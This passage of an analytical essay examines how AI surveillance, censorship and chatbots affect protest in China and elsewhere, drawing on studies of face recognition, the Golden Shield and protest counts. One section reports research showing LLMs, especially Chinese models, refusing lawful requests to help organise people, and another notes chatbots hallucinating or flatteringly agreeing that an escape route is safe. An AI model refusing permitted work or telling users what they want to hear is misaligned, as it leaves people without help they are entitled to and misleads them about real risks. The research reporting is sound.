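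Some of the bad data comes from the government itself. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials need figures that make them look competent. Officials may under-report incidents when leaders in the capital demand stability, and exaggerate threats when those leaders demand vigilance. If one county reports only two of its ten protests and another reports all five of its protests, a model trained on the reports will rate the first county as calmer, even though it had twice as many protests.

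Officials can also distort the results of an accurate system for their own purposes. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest.

Roberts sees a benefit for rulers, telling Truex that a government that processes information by machine depends less on people whose interests differ from its own. That probably depends on how the information reaches the government. A local official can easily leave a protest out of a written report but would find it harder to hide one from cameras that send pictures directly to the capital.

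Bad data might also matter less than these arguments suggest. A commenter on Farrell's article objected that China's ruling party has been in power since 1949 without knowing precisely what its people think. Reports from local officials and informants were good enough in the past and may continue to be. This is a fair point about the regime's survival, but it leaves open whether the party could have avoided crises with better information.

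### Does a regime mind punishing innocent people?

Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument relies on false positives harming the regime. False positives waste officers' time, create grievances and show people that obedience does not keep them safe, but a ruthless government might accept these harms.

How much error limits the police depends partly on what they do with an alarm. If one alarm in 102 is correct, they act against 101 innocent people for each organiser they stop. If they respond with a telephone warning that costs two dollars, they pay about 200 dollars for each organiser they reach. If they respond with a year in prison, they must imprison 101 innocent people for a year to hold one organiser. Error therefore limits harsh pre-emptive repression much more than mild repression, and a government can use an inaccurate system to decide whom to call, follow or keep off a train.

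Punishing innocent people can also weaken deterrence, because people stay at home to avoid the additional risk of marching. The citizen in the earlier example will march if doing so adds less than 0.5 percentage points to her risk of punishment. If the police punish 2 per cent of marchers and nobody else, she stays at home. If they also punish 1.6 per cent of the people who stay at home, marching adds only 0.4 points, and she goes. If recognition software lets the police punish 10 per cent of marchers, marching adds 8.4 points even with the same mistakes, and she stays at home.

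Neither calculation includes the anger that mistakes cause. In communist Poland, surveillance provoked protest where an organisation was ready to use people's anger, and mistakes that affected thousands of families could do the same. A regime that faces no such organisation can tolerate more mistakes.

### When people believe the system works

A system doesn't have to be accurate to keep people at home. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare AI surveillance to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison where one guard could watch any inmate at any time. Prisoners who cannot tell whether the guard is watching have to behave as if he is. A government that advertises all-seeing AI can likewise frighten people it cannot monitor. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff".

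The joining condition shows how a bluff can deter a citizen who will accept at most a 0.5 per cent risk of punishment. She goes to a march if she knows the true risk is 0.1 per cent, but stays at home if she believes it is 5 per cent. The police can keep her at home without arresting anybody, but they have to maintain that belief. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* cites research in which personal legal threats and the certainty of government surveillance led to more self-censorship than laws stating what the authorities would tolerate. A few well-publicised arrests may therefore sustain the bluff better than a new law.

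The more people believe the bluff, the more they hide their opinions, which leaves both the rulers and their software with worse information. The bluff can also fail suddenly. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite research showing that people who see an algorithm make mistakes become less willing to trust it, and they expect fear to turn to anger once the system's weaknesses become common knowledge.

The need for common knowledge helps the regime. A citizen who privately doubts that the cameras work may still stay at home because she thinks her neighbours believe they do and that she would march alone. Publishing a failure widely should therefore do more than letting people discover it one at a time, and Anastasopoulos and Lian urge democracies and civil society groups to document such failures publicly and repeatedly.

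Careless advice about the accuracy of these systems could get people arrested. Software that is poor at predicting who will protest may still be very good at identifying a marcher whose photograph is on file. An activist who hears only that AI surveillance is a bluff might march with her face uncovered.

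## Which parts of organising does AI make cheaper?

Organisers in a repressive state have to find allies, build trust, agree on a plan, produce material and accept the risk of punishment. AI makes it much easier to produce material and look things up. For example, an activist who wants to know whether to cover her face at a march can ask a chatbot and get an answer in her own language within seconds, though it may be wrong. AI does far less about trust and risk, which matter more where the state punishes protest heavily.

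### A leaflet in five languages

Suppose an organiser wants to translate a 400-word leaflet into five languages. At ten cents a word, human translators would charge 200 dollars and might take several days. At the price assumed earlier for censors, ten cents per million tokens, an LLM would do it for less than a cent. She would still want a speaker of each language to check the translations, because a mistake about the time or place could send people to the wrong corner. Checking then becomes the main cost, as it does for censors.

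LLMs can also explain difficult documents. Kenyans campaigning against a finance bill used ChatGPT and similar models to turn legal language into short questions and answers for WhatsApp and text messages, according to Global Voices' *How Kenyans are using AI during protests* (2025).

*How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth 2025) describes software that drafts campaign messages once an organiser has picked some examples, an audience and a tone. But Chenoweth adds that "content alone does not drive social movements". Pan similarly told Truex that people have limited attention, even if information costs nothing to produce.

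AI helps organisers less when they work in less common languages, because the tools often work badly in those languages or are not available. These limits also protect organisers by hampering automated censorship in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. A better Uyghur model would help any organisers or censors who could get access to it.

### Searching documents and footage

AI can save even more labour on research. Roberts suggested to Truex that people in China, where the government has crushed most independent organisations, could use AI agents to search official documents for evidence of corruption or material for a court case against a local government. That work used to need an organisation with staff.

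Russian activists used AI to look for fraud in the 2018 presidential election. The government had put cameras in polling stations, which produced millions of hours of footage. Watching one million hours would take 500 people a year of full-time work. The activists' software counted the people who entered, voted and left, and picked out unusual movements near the ballot boxes, which helped the activists find likely cases of ballot stuffing. The government then stopped releasing election footage, according to a participant in the Chenoweth workshop.

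Human rights groups have used similar methods to look for evidence of war crimes in Syria, analysing satellite images and social media posts, according to *How Autocrats Weaponize AI* (Cevallos, 2025). Cevallos, who helps to run an AI programme at CANVAS, an organisation that trains activists, also describes a Carnegie Mellon University project that searched more than 250,000 YouTube comments for hate speech during the Rohingya crisis in Myanmar. Such evidence can give people a reason to protest, but they can't learn from it whether their neighbours will join them.

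Using software for research may also make a group harder to infiltrate, because the group needs fewer people. If each helper has a 2 per cent chance of being an informer, a group of 20 has a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one, while a group of five has a 10 per cent chance. But if AI does the work of the other 15, the group has to trust the company that runs the AI.

### Software and advice

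Organisers can now build simple software without a programmer by describing what they want to an LLM, a practice called vibe coding. They can also customise an existing chatbot. One Kenyan released a "Corrupt Politicians GPT" that lists the scandals linked to any politician a user names, according to Citizen Digital's *How custom ChatGPT tools became the new face of Kenyan civic education*. Somebody who understands security still needs to check the code of any app that stores members' names, because a flaw could give the police the whole list.

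AI contributes less to activists' security than some writers suggest. The messaging app Signal and Amnesty International's Mobile Verification Toolkit do not depend on AI, although Cevallos counts both among the AI tools that protect activists. Signal protects messages with conventional cryptography, and the toolkit searches phones for known traces of spyware.

Chatbots can explain how to use such tools, but they sometimes hallucinate, confidently stating made-up information. They also tend to agree with the user, so if an organiser asks whether her escape route is safe, a chatbot may say it is without having any information about that street.

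Participants in the 2024 workshop proposed using AI to study how police behave before, during and after protests, and to follow their movements in real time. Organisers could then choose better times and routes. Another proposal was to have AI predict which members are infiltrators or provocateurs, but this runs into the base-rate problem that hampers the police. Suppose a movement has 1,000 members, 10 of whom are informers, and the software classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly. It flags nine informers and 99 loyal members, so only one accusation in 12 is right. A movement that accused 99 loyal members of treachery might not survive, whereas a police force can withstand having questioned 99 innocent people.

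### Does AI free organisers to meet people?

In December 2025 the Lab held another workshop, with more technologists and activists. Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian (2026), in *AI for Democracy Movements*, report that some of the views from the year before were out of date because AI had advanced quickly. Most participants agreed that movements could not risk rejecting AI, since their opponents were already using it. They also agreed that people should remain responsible for strategy and values, and that movements needed a shared code of conduct.

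They disagreed about how far AI should influence strategy. Some saw value in training a model on a movement's plans and having it play the government, so that organisers could prepare for the response. Others worried that organisers would let software write the plan. They also saw a tension between letting activists experiment freely and developing tools centrally for the problems that matter most. Free experimentation is quick, but groups keep what they learn to themselves and repeat each other's work.

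Perhaps the most important uncertainty was whether AI would strengthen or weaken the personal ties on which movements depend. In the optimistic case, it takes over routine work and gives organisers more time to meet people. Suppose an organiser spends 15 hours a week on paperwork and 25 hours meeting people, and needs ten hours of conversation to win one person's trust. If AI cuts the paperwork to five hours, she can spend 35 hours meeting people and win the trust of 3.5 people a week instead of 2.5. Cutting her paperwork by two-thirds therefore increases the number of people she recruits by only 40 per cent.

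In the pessimistic case, AI replaces the routine work through which people became organisers. A student who spends an evening folding leaflets meets other members, and later she may run the group. If nobody needs her help, she may never come. Tufekci makes a similar argument about social media and the slow work of preparing a march.

Some groups have tried using chatbots to talk with supporters. A chatbot can answer a supporter's questions, suggest something for her to do and check later whether she did it. Chenoweth and colleagues report that the organisers were surprised that many people responded well even when they knew they were talking to software. The organisers suspected that people liked getting a reply to what they had said, which mass emails don't offer. The novelty may wear off if every campaign does the same.

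AI could save organisers a lot of time. Ten-minute conversations with 10,000 sympathisers would take one person about ten months of full-time work, while a chatbot could hold them all in a day. But unlike most private conversations in person, these would leave a written record of 10,000 people's political views and plans. Police who obtained it could do much of their detection work without an informer.

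### A newsreader nobody can arrest

AI can lower the risk of speaking in public by letting people speak through a generated presenter. After Venezuela's disputed presidential election in July 2024, independent journalists faced arrest, and appearing on camera became dangerous. A group of Latin American media organisations created two AI-generated newsreaders, La Chama and El Pana, for a project called Operación Retuit. Journalists still found and checked the news, and the avatars presented it. Malý and Staunæs argue in *Synthetic dissidents* that this works because repression depends on linking what somebody said to a person the state can punish.

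Face and voice recognition can't identify a newsreader who doesn't exist. But the police can still look for the person who uploaded the video or for the reporter's sources, and a story that only three people witnessed may expose all three. Before AI, journalists could already hide their identities by publishing unsigned articles or broadcasting from exile. AI adds a cheap way for people inside the country to make news with a human-looking presenter, which viewers may prefer. Malý and Staunæs give no figures for how many people watched or how many arrests the avatars prevented.

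They accept that synthetic personas "protect speech more than they create coordination". An avatar can report a protest, but it can't march in the next one or show that anyone was willing to take a risk. In Belarus, opponents of President Alexander Lukashenko presented a chatbot, Yas Gaspadar, as a candidate for parliament. The opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya joked that the best thing about him was that he "cannot be arrested". Because the chatbot faced no such risk, its defiance proved little about anyone's commitment. By contrast, Kazimierz Świtoń's hunger strike in communist Poland won him trust because it was dangerous and unpleasant.

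A regime can also make avatars. Malý and Staunæs warn that a regime could create a fake opposition or dismiss real dissent as artificial. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried that movements would lose credibility by using AI-generated images, and pointed to public anger at AI-generated advertisements from McDonald's and Coca-Cola.

### Will anyone else come?

Before joining a protest, people want to know that others will come, and AI may make that harder to judge. Ten thousand differently worded posts in support of a march used to be fair evidence of wide support, because somebody had to write each one. Now one person could produce them all in an afternoon, including a police officer trying to lure protesters to a particular square. The 2025 workshop asked whether activists should send politicians AI-written messages from supposed constituents. Such campaigns give politicians more reason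 to ignore genuine letters.

A chatbot that contacts supporters privately doesn't solve this problem either, because private conversations don't create common knowledge. The chatbot could tell each person that 900 others had promised to come, but they would have to trust the chatbot, its operator and 900 promises that took no effort or risk to make.

AI can lower the physical risk during a protest more easily than the risk of punishment afterwards. Suppose a citizen will march only if her total risk of punishment is below 0.5 per cent. If her risk of arrest during the march is 0.6 per cent and a live map of police positions halves it, she goes. But if the police can also use camera footage to identify and punish one marcher in a hundred over the following weeks, her total risk is about 1.3 per cent and she stays at home. The map doesn't reduce the risk of being identified from footage, though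 wearing a mask might.

### How good is the evidence that AI helps?

Most of the evidence is examples and organisers' impressions. In a CANVAS survey that Cevallos cites, 97.1 per cent of activists and partner organisations wanted to learn more about using AI in their work. They were already in contact with a training organisation, and their interest doesn't show that AI helps them. *The Dawn of Generative AI-Enabled Political Activism* (2026) examines how young Kenyans used ChatGPT in the protests of June 2024, but one wave of protest isn't enough to tell how many people would have come out without ChatGPT.

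In their April 2026 report, Chenoweth and colleagues wrote that the field still needed rigorous evaluation of these tools. Their research group planned one such evaluation for autumn and winter 2026. A convincing study might give AI tools to randomly chosen local groups and compare their turnout with that of other groups. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues used a similar method in Hong Kong, where they randomly assigned incentives to attend a march. Counting the messages each group sent would be easier but would be a poor measure of turnout.

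The evidence about persuasion is better, but it concerns voting rather than organising. Experiments have found that LLMs can change how people say they will vote. Pan told Truex that she doubts these effects will be as large in real campaigns, where all sides use the same tools and compete for attention. Roberts said that research on messages tailored to individuals had not found large effects so far, although they might still matter for a few important people.

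### Who runs the chatbot?

Most people use a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers. Roberts compared this with television before cable, when a few channels supplied most people's news and governments could easily influence them. Social media let millions of people produce information, and AI may be concentrating that production again. This gives a government three ways to interfere with an organiser's work.

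A regime can block an AI service. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and although some people get round the block, most use the services that are available.

A regime can demand a movement's records from an AI provider. Participants in the 2024 workshop pointed out that when a movement develops its strategy on a company's platform, it also stores its plans there. OpenAI's reports on users linked to China's police describe what those users asked for, sometimes in detail, and a provider can see a dissident's requests in the same way. A foreign company may refuse to hand over these records, but a domestic one may have no choice.

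A regime can also require companies to censor their models. China's August 2023 rules forbid AI services from producing content that incites subversion or harms the country's image. Services with "the capacity for social mobilization" must pass a security assessment before release.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models each of 145 questions about Chinese politics 100 times. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time.

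Some answers were worse than refusals, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so general differences in quality do not explain it. The language of the question does not fully explain it either, because Chinese models also refused more often than American ones in English. Pan and Xu do not claim to prove that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and came out before the 2023 rules took effect, but its academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate. Three of the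 four Chinese models date from 2023.

Those tests concerned information. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models would help people organise. They wrote 72 requests about lawful, nonviolent political activity, some asking for help expressing an opinion and others for help organising people. They made three versions of each request, 216 in all, changing only the names of the cities and the government to place the activity in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. They put the requests in English to four Chinese and four American models. The table shows the share that each group of models refused.

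| Type of request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented country | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Expressing an opinion, all settings | 32.6% | 0.5% |
| Organising people, all settings | 59.7% | 15.0% |

The Chinese model Kimi offered a practical plan when researchers asked for help with a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but when they changed the city names to Chinese ones, it refused and referred them to official channels. The Chinese models also refused 53.7 per cent of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 23.6 per cent of requests to express support for it. This resembles the pattern King and colleagues found in the censorship of Chinese social media. But the chatbots were stricter than the censors about criticism, refusing 42 per cent of requests that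 criticised a government without asking for help organising.

When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused outright less often but gave more evasive answers. They were still much less willing to help people organise than to help them express an opinion. The study can't show whether regulation, training data or cautious developers caused this. American models also refused almost a quarter of requests set in China, but none set in a foreign democracy, so an organiser who gets round China's block on these models may still get less help than a Canadian would.

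The researchers then asked the Chinese models to rate how far the same requests involved organising people, instead of helping with them. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi never refused, and their ratings matched the researchers' own between 91 and 100 per cent of the time. ByteDance's Doubao refused to rate some of the requests. Censors need models to sort messages by their potential for collective action, so a model that refuses to help an organiser can still work well for a censor looking for her.

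Russia, like China, has restricted models. The Russian chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer questions about political figures when researchers asked in Russian, according to *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025). Some of these refusals may be harmless, since the researchers sometimes counted statements that a model didn't know the person as refusals.

Open-weight models offer organisers a way to avoid all three kinds of interference. An organiser with a suitable computer can run one offline, so it keeps working during an internet shutdown and no company sees the conversation. Pan noted that leading Chinese models are open-weight and that users can retrain them to remove some of the political restrictions. Retraining takes technical skill, and a model small enough for an ordinary laptop is less capable than the best commercial ones. Organisers also depend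 on companies continuing to release their models. If police seize the laptop, they may find the plans on it.

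## Has AI surveillance reduced protest in China?

Chinese police had face recognition years before Chinese organisers had chatbots, so if AI helps regimes more than their opponents, the effect should have appeared in China first. There are signs of it. Researchers have found that unrest breaks out less easily where police have bought a lot of face recognition, and that older digital surveillance led to more arrests of activists. But local protests over wages and property remain common, and in 2022 people in many cities joined the country's boldest political protests for decades, despite one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems.

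### What police buy after unrest

The most direct test is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues, which studies face recognition, whereas Cao, Li and Yue tested censorship software. The economists took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports around the world. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from companies that make face-recognition software. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of these purchases. In one, from 2018, a police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

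The researchers compared each prefecture, an administrative area between a county and a province, with itself over time. After a quarter with more unrest, its security agencies bought more face recognition. On the study's averages, roughly 18 more episodes of unrest (one standard deviation) preceded 0.7 more contracts (0.2 standard deviations). Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back, so the police seem to have been reacting to events. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

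### A test that uses the weather

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the places that buy the most face recognition often have the most unrest. A simple comparison might suggest that the technology caused protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked for times when unrest became more likely for a reason the police had not created.

The researchers used the weather, which affects how easily people can gather and police can move. A statistical procedure searched 18 weather measures, including rain, thunder, wind and visibility, for the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather predicted little by itself, but it mattered on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China, presumably because people were already angry about something. They then tested whether the same favourable weather produced less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought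 more face recognition.

With every quantity measured in standard deviations from its average, their main result is approximately

unrest = 0.92 × *W* − 0.008 × *A* − 0.23 × *W* × *A*

*W* is how favourable the weather is to unrest, and *A* is how much face recognition the police had bought by the previous quarter. The last term matters most because it measures how much the purchases weaken the weather's effect on unrest.

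| Face recognition bought so far | Rise in unrest when *W* rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.92 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.69 |
| Two standard deviations above average | 0.46 |

A one-standard-deviation increase in purchases therefore cut the effect of favourable weather on protest by about a quarter. The cut was more than half where police had bought both face recognition and cameras, but cameras alone made no clear difference. Face recognition bought by hospitals, schools and state banks made no clear difference, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect some local governments' liking for new technology. Beraja told MIT News, in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, that the finding suggests the technology "is effective in chilling unrest".

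### How far to trust the result

The estimate is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from almost no reduction in the effect of the weather to a reduction of about half. The range was about 2 to 54 per cent after the researchers allowed for differences in income, population and government revenue.

The result also applies more to surges in unrest than to its usual level. In a quarter with average weather, a prefecture with one standard deviation more face recognition had about 0.15 fewer episodes of unrest, out of an average of 2.4. With the full set of adjustments, the difference shrank to 0.04. These figures may understate the effect, since police buy more face recognition where they expect unrest, but they are not evidence that it greatly reduced the total number of episodes.

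Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to boycott something. The results were similar for each type. But the number of episodes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18.5 per quarter against an average of 2.4, so a few places or periods may have shaped the result. The study's averages also imply nearly 20,000 episodes, about twice its stated total.

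Beraja and colleagues identified purchases of face recognition by the seller. Some of the sellers also make hardware, so some contracts may have been for other products, and a signed contract is not evidence that a system worked or that officers used it against protesters. Police also did not buy at random. A city that spends heavily on face recognition may also recruit more informers or put more pressure on local journalists, and either could reduce the unrest that reaches the news. The researchers checked several alternative explanations, including police hiring and local leaders' desire for promotion, and none of them explained the result.

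Censorship is the hardest of the remaining possibilities to rule out, because GDELT depends on published news. The researchers argue that censors generally leave reports of local unrest alone. That fits what Qin and colleagues found on Weibo up to 2013, but it is less true now. Freedom House (2026), a US organisation that monitors political freedom, followed 2,970 posts about protest on Douyin, China's version of TikTok, in the second half of 2025, and two-thirds of them disappeared.

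Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data end in 2020, before police could use LLMs to read messages and write reports. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a suspected Chinese government-aligned intelligence operation that misused its Claude models, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026).

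The second half of *AI-tocracy* concerns the companies that sell the software. After winning its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 per cent. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Some of the new products were for shops and other businesses, so police demand did not hold back the rest of the industry. In Dragu and Lupu's model, the contest between government and opposition does not affect the level of technology, *t*. If Beraja and colleagues are right, repression itself raises *t*, and contracts prompted by protest can fund tools that make later protest harder.

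### Arrests instead of welfare

Surveillance can also change how a government prevents protest. In *To Repress or to Co-opt*, the political scientist Xu Xu starts from the problem that a ruler does not know who the regime's committed opponents are, because people hide their real views. Xu calls these opponents radicals and the larger, less determined group of discontented people moderates. A big protest needs both. A ruler who can't identify the radicals can still satisfy the moderates with clinics, pensions and farm subsidies, which go to everyone. Once he can identify the radicals, arresting them is cheaper.

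Surveillance can make arrests a cheaper way to prevent protest than public services. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a county can prevent a protest either by spending 10 million yuan on services or by arresting all 50 of its radicals, at 50,000 yuan per arrest. If only one arrest in ten catches a radical, the police must make 500 arrests at a total cost of 25 million yuan, so services are cheaper. If surveillance raises the success rate to one in two, the police need only 100 arrests, which cost 5 million yuan. Arrests become cheaper than services once more than one in four catches a radical.

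Xu tested this in nearly 3,000 counties, which a national police system called the Golden Shield reached at different times. The first phase linked population records to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations, and searched websites for keywords. If somebody on a blacklist of petitioners (people who take complaints to higher officials) booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. The second phase added street cameras. Most of the system is record-keeping and does not need machine learning, although the authorities later added face recognition.

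Local governments in about 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005. Xu compared spending growth in their counties with growth in counties where the system was not ready. The difference is the effect of surveillance if spending in both groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace. Counties with the finished system spent 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts. Adjusting for each county's spending in the previous year gives an estimate of 3.6 per cent, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

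Xu measured arrests with a US congressional commission's list of political prisoners, comparing 660 counties that piloted the street cameras between 2008 and 2012 with other counties. Pilot counties each detained about 0.1 more activists a year, nearly doubling the very low average of 0.13. That comes to about 63 more known prisoners a year across all 660 counties. The real number is probably higher, since outsiders do not hear of every arrest.

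By 2017 the pilot counties were no longer detaining more activists than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the active dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide from the cameras, but he can't tell which from his data.

Co-optation declined relative to other counties, as the theory predicts. Counties that had finished the first phase spent about 29 million yuan more on security than other counties, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. Their welfare spending still grew, but more slowly. Areas in the camera pilots had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds and 4.7 per cent lower grain output than they would have had otherwise. The grain figure is weaker evidence than the spending figures because the pilots mostly involved city cameras, and harvests shrink when towns spread over farmland. Xu did, however, adjust for population,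 land area and industrial output.

Xu did not measure protest, so the study can't show that the arrests prevented any. It does suggest that surveillance harms even people who never think of protesting, because a government that can find its opponents has less reason to look after everybody else.

### When people mind being watched

Poland's secret police provoked protest partly because people could see them at work. Xu and the researchers who studied the Polish police think digital surveillance is easier to disguise. Xu expects governments to publicise a few arrests as a warning but hide the surveillance that led to them.

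That strategy depends on what citizens know, which Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, tested with two online experiments in China in March and April 2023. Each had more than 1,000 participants from a different survey company. All of them read about the benefits of surveillance, such as public safety. The researchers told one randomly chosen group nothing more. They told a second group that the state uses surveillance to monitor the whole population, a third that the state uses it to repress particular dissidents, and a fourth both things. Everyone then said how far they supported four measures:

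1. cameras in public places;
2. cameras in residential compounds;
3. tracking of a phone's location;
4. monitoring of what people do on their phones.

Participants who had read about political control supported surveillance significantly less, and the drop was larger for more intrusive measures. People mostly accepted both kinds of camera, but support fell sharply for phone monitoring. Chen and Zhan call the point where perceived risks outweigh benefits the "resistance threshold".

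The anonymous survey measured only opinions, though, and lower support is very different from protest. Most participants were internet users under 40, who may dislike phone monitoring more than older people do. Fear could also have led some participants in every group to overstate their support, which would distort the overall levels of support more than the differences between groups.

Chen and Zhan also interviewed police officers in a southern Chinese city between August and October 2022. Officers needed the province's permission to read somebody's WeChat data, but only the city's permission to see where a phone had been. They preferred location data to other tools because it was convenient and accurate. The location data comes from phone masts and requires no AI.

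So the tool officers liked best was among those the public liked least. A government that advertises such tracking to frighten people, as in the panopticon bluff, may also make them angrier about it, while hiding it keeps public support but loses some of the deterrent effect.

### The red codes in Henan

Officials in Henan, a province in central China, made that trade-off visible in June 2022. Several small rural banks there had frozen their customers' savings in April, and depositors from all over the country planned to go to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. During the pandemic, everyone needed a green health code on their phone to enter buildings or use public transport, and a red code meant quarantine. According to Chen and Zhan, the codes relied on location data from state telecom companies and software from firms such as Tencent and Alibaba.

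The depositors had no link to any outbreak, but their health codes turned red. On 22 June the city's disciplinary commission announced that it had punished five officials for arranging red codes for 1,317 depositors.

The codes made pre-emptive repression very easy. Officials changed an entry in a database instead of stationing officers at every railway station, and ticket gates and security guards enforced the change. The banks' records already showed who had lost money, so officials did not need AI to predict who would protest, and the calibration dilemma hardly arose.

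But the false red codes were easy to expose. Depositors who had been nowhere near an infection knew their codes were wrong, and could show pictures of them to others with the same problem. The news spread widely and angered many other people too, since every citizen depended on the same app. The red codes delayed the protest by a few weeks, but on 10 July about a thousand depositors gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch. Men in plain clothes broke up the protest by beating them and dragging them away, which took no technology. The next day the financial regulator announced that it would start repaying the smaller accounts.

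### Counting protests

Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor is the fullest current count of protests in China. It draws on news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media, and uses a machine-learning program from Doublethink Lab, a non-governmental organisation, to find relevant posts. Here AI helps the state's critics, since finding protest videos by hand would take far more people.

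Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* gives 5,343 events for the year, 44 per cent more than in 2024. The number then fell sharply.

| Quarter | Events counted | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 1,392 | +45% |
| October to December 2025 | 1,363 | +8% |
| April to June 2026 | 846 | −45% |
| July to September 2026 | 948 | −33% |

The last row comes from a Taiwanese news report, 吳 (2026), in *中國「異見」遍地開花！*. The monitor's running total had reached 16,845 events since June 2022.

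Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) attributes the sharp fall in recorded protests early in 2026 to online censorship rather than to more effective suppression of protest itself. On 12 February the internet regulator ordered platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". By Freedom House's preliminary estimate, the number of protest posts on Douyin from March to June was half what it had been in the year before the order. A similar campaign early in 2024 also led to a lasting drop.

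The loss of posts could account for the whole fall. The count for April to June 2025 must have been about 1,540. If censorship caused the monitor to miss 45 per cent of the events it would once have found, it would have listed about 1,540 a year later instead of 846, and protest did not fall. If it missed a smaller share, protest did fall. Nobody knows the true share, because an event with dozens of videos is much harder to hide than one with a single clip. Freedom House says only that censorship probably explains much of the difference.

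Even before 2026, the monitor recorded only some of China's protests. Its research lead, Kevin Slaten, said that "real-world protests are much higher than what we capture" and that he did not know how many times higher, Tibetan Review reports. The count is therefore a minimum, but it can show that protest is common, where it happens and who takes part. It can also show a trend while censorship stays roughly constant, as it may have done for much of 2025. Because no comparable country lacks AI surveillance, the count can't show how many protests China would have had without it.

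The rise in protests in 2025 rules out the strongest claim for AI surveillance, that it has made public protest in China rare. The economy probably affected the number of protests more than surveillance did that year. In the four months before the 2026 Lunar New Year, protests over unpaid wages were 60 per cent more common than in the same months a year earlier, as more companies ran out of money to pay their workers.

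### Wages and politics

Most of these protests do not challenge the Communist Party. Tibetan Review reports that about 85 per cent of the events recorded since 2022 have concerned economic grievances. Between April and June 2026, homeowners led 36 per cent of the protests, often over the fees charged by property managers. Workers led 24 per cent and rural residents 18 per cent.

The joining condition helps to explain why surveillance might stop political protest but have little effect on these protests. Suppose a builder is owed 30,000 yuan, and joining a protest at the building site raises his chance of getting it by ten percentage points. Joining is then worth 3,000 yuan to him. If he would pay 10,000 yuan to avoid ten days in detention, he will join unless the risk of detention is above 30 per cent. The citizen in the earlier example, who wanted a fairer government, stayed at home once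 the risk passed 0.5 per cent. Cameras that raised the risk from 0.1 to 2 per cent would keep her at home but would not change his decision.

The Chinese Communist Party does not tolerate protests that challenge its leadership, according to the UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2026), but it often tolerates small economic ones. Freedom House found signs of repression, such as arrests or violence, in 48 per cent of protests by small businesses since January 2025, up from 39 per cent before then.

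By contrast, there is almost no organised opposition in public. Civicus Monitor's *China*, an October 2026 review of civic freedoms, describes how the authorities quickly repress protests and have shut down critical groups. AI surveillance may help prevent organised opposition by finding new groups while they are small. But the Communist Party was able to suppress it without AI. In 1998 activists tried to register an opposition party, the China Democracy Party, and the authorities broke it up with arrests and long prison sentences before the Golden Shield was running.

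A protest can also change from one kind to the other within hours. In August 2025, residents of Jiangyou, in Sichuan province, heard that students had beaten a girl and the police had treated them leniently. Hundreds gathered outside the government building, and the police moved against them. That evening thousands came out, and some chanted "give us back democracy". In Chongqing in June 2026, a protest over a man who had tortured cats and dogs lasted four days, and grew after the police detained some of those who came on the first day.

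Freedom House has recorded at least 30 cases since 2024 in which harm to a vulnerable person or, in Chongqing, to animals brought hundreds of people into the streets. These protests formed without a long period of organising that the police could have detected. Surveillance might have found the first few people to complain, but they looked like any other angry residents, and early repression in both cities made the crowds larger.

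Homeowners are building something closer to an organisation through owners' committees, which they have a legal right to form. Freedom House counted a record 18 protests about these committees between April and June 2026. Some residents objected to officials or property companies obstructing a committee, while others accused their own committee of colluding with the property managers. The committees have a narrow purpose, but they give neighbours practice in choosing leaders and making decisions together, which Tufekci thinks movements built quickly on social media often lack.

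### Blank paper

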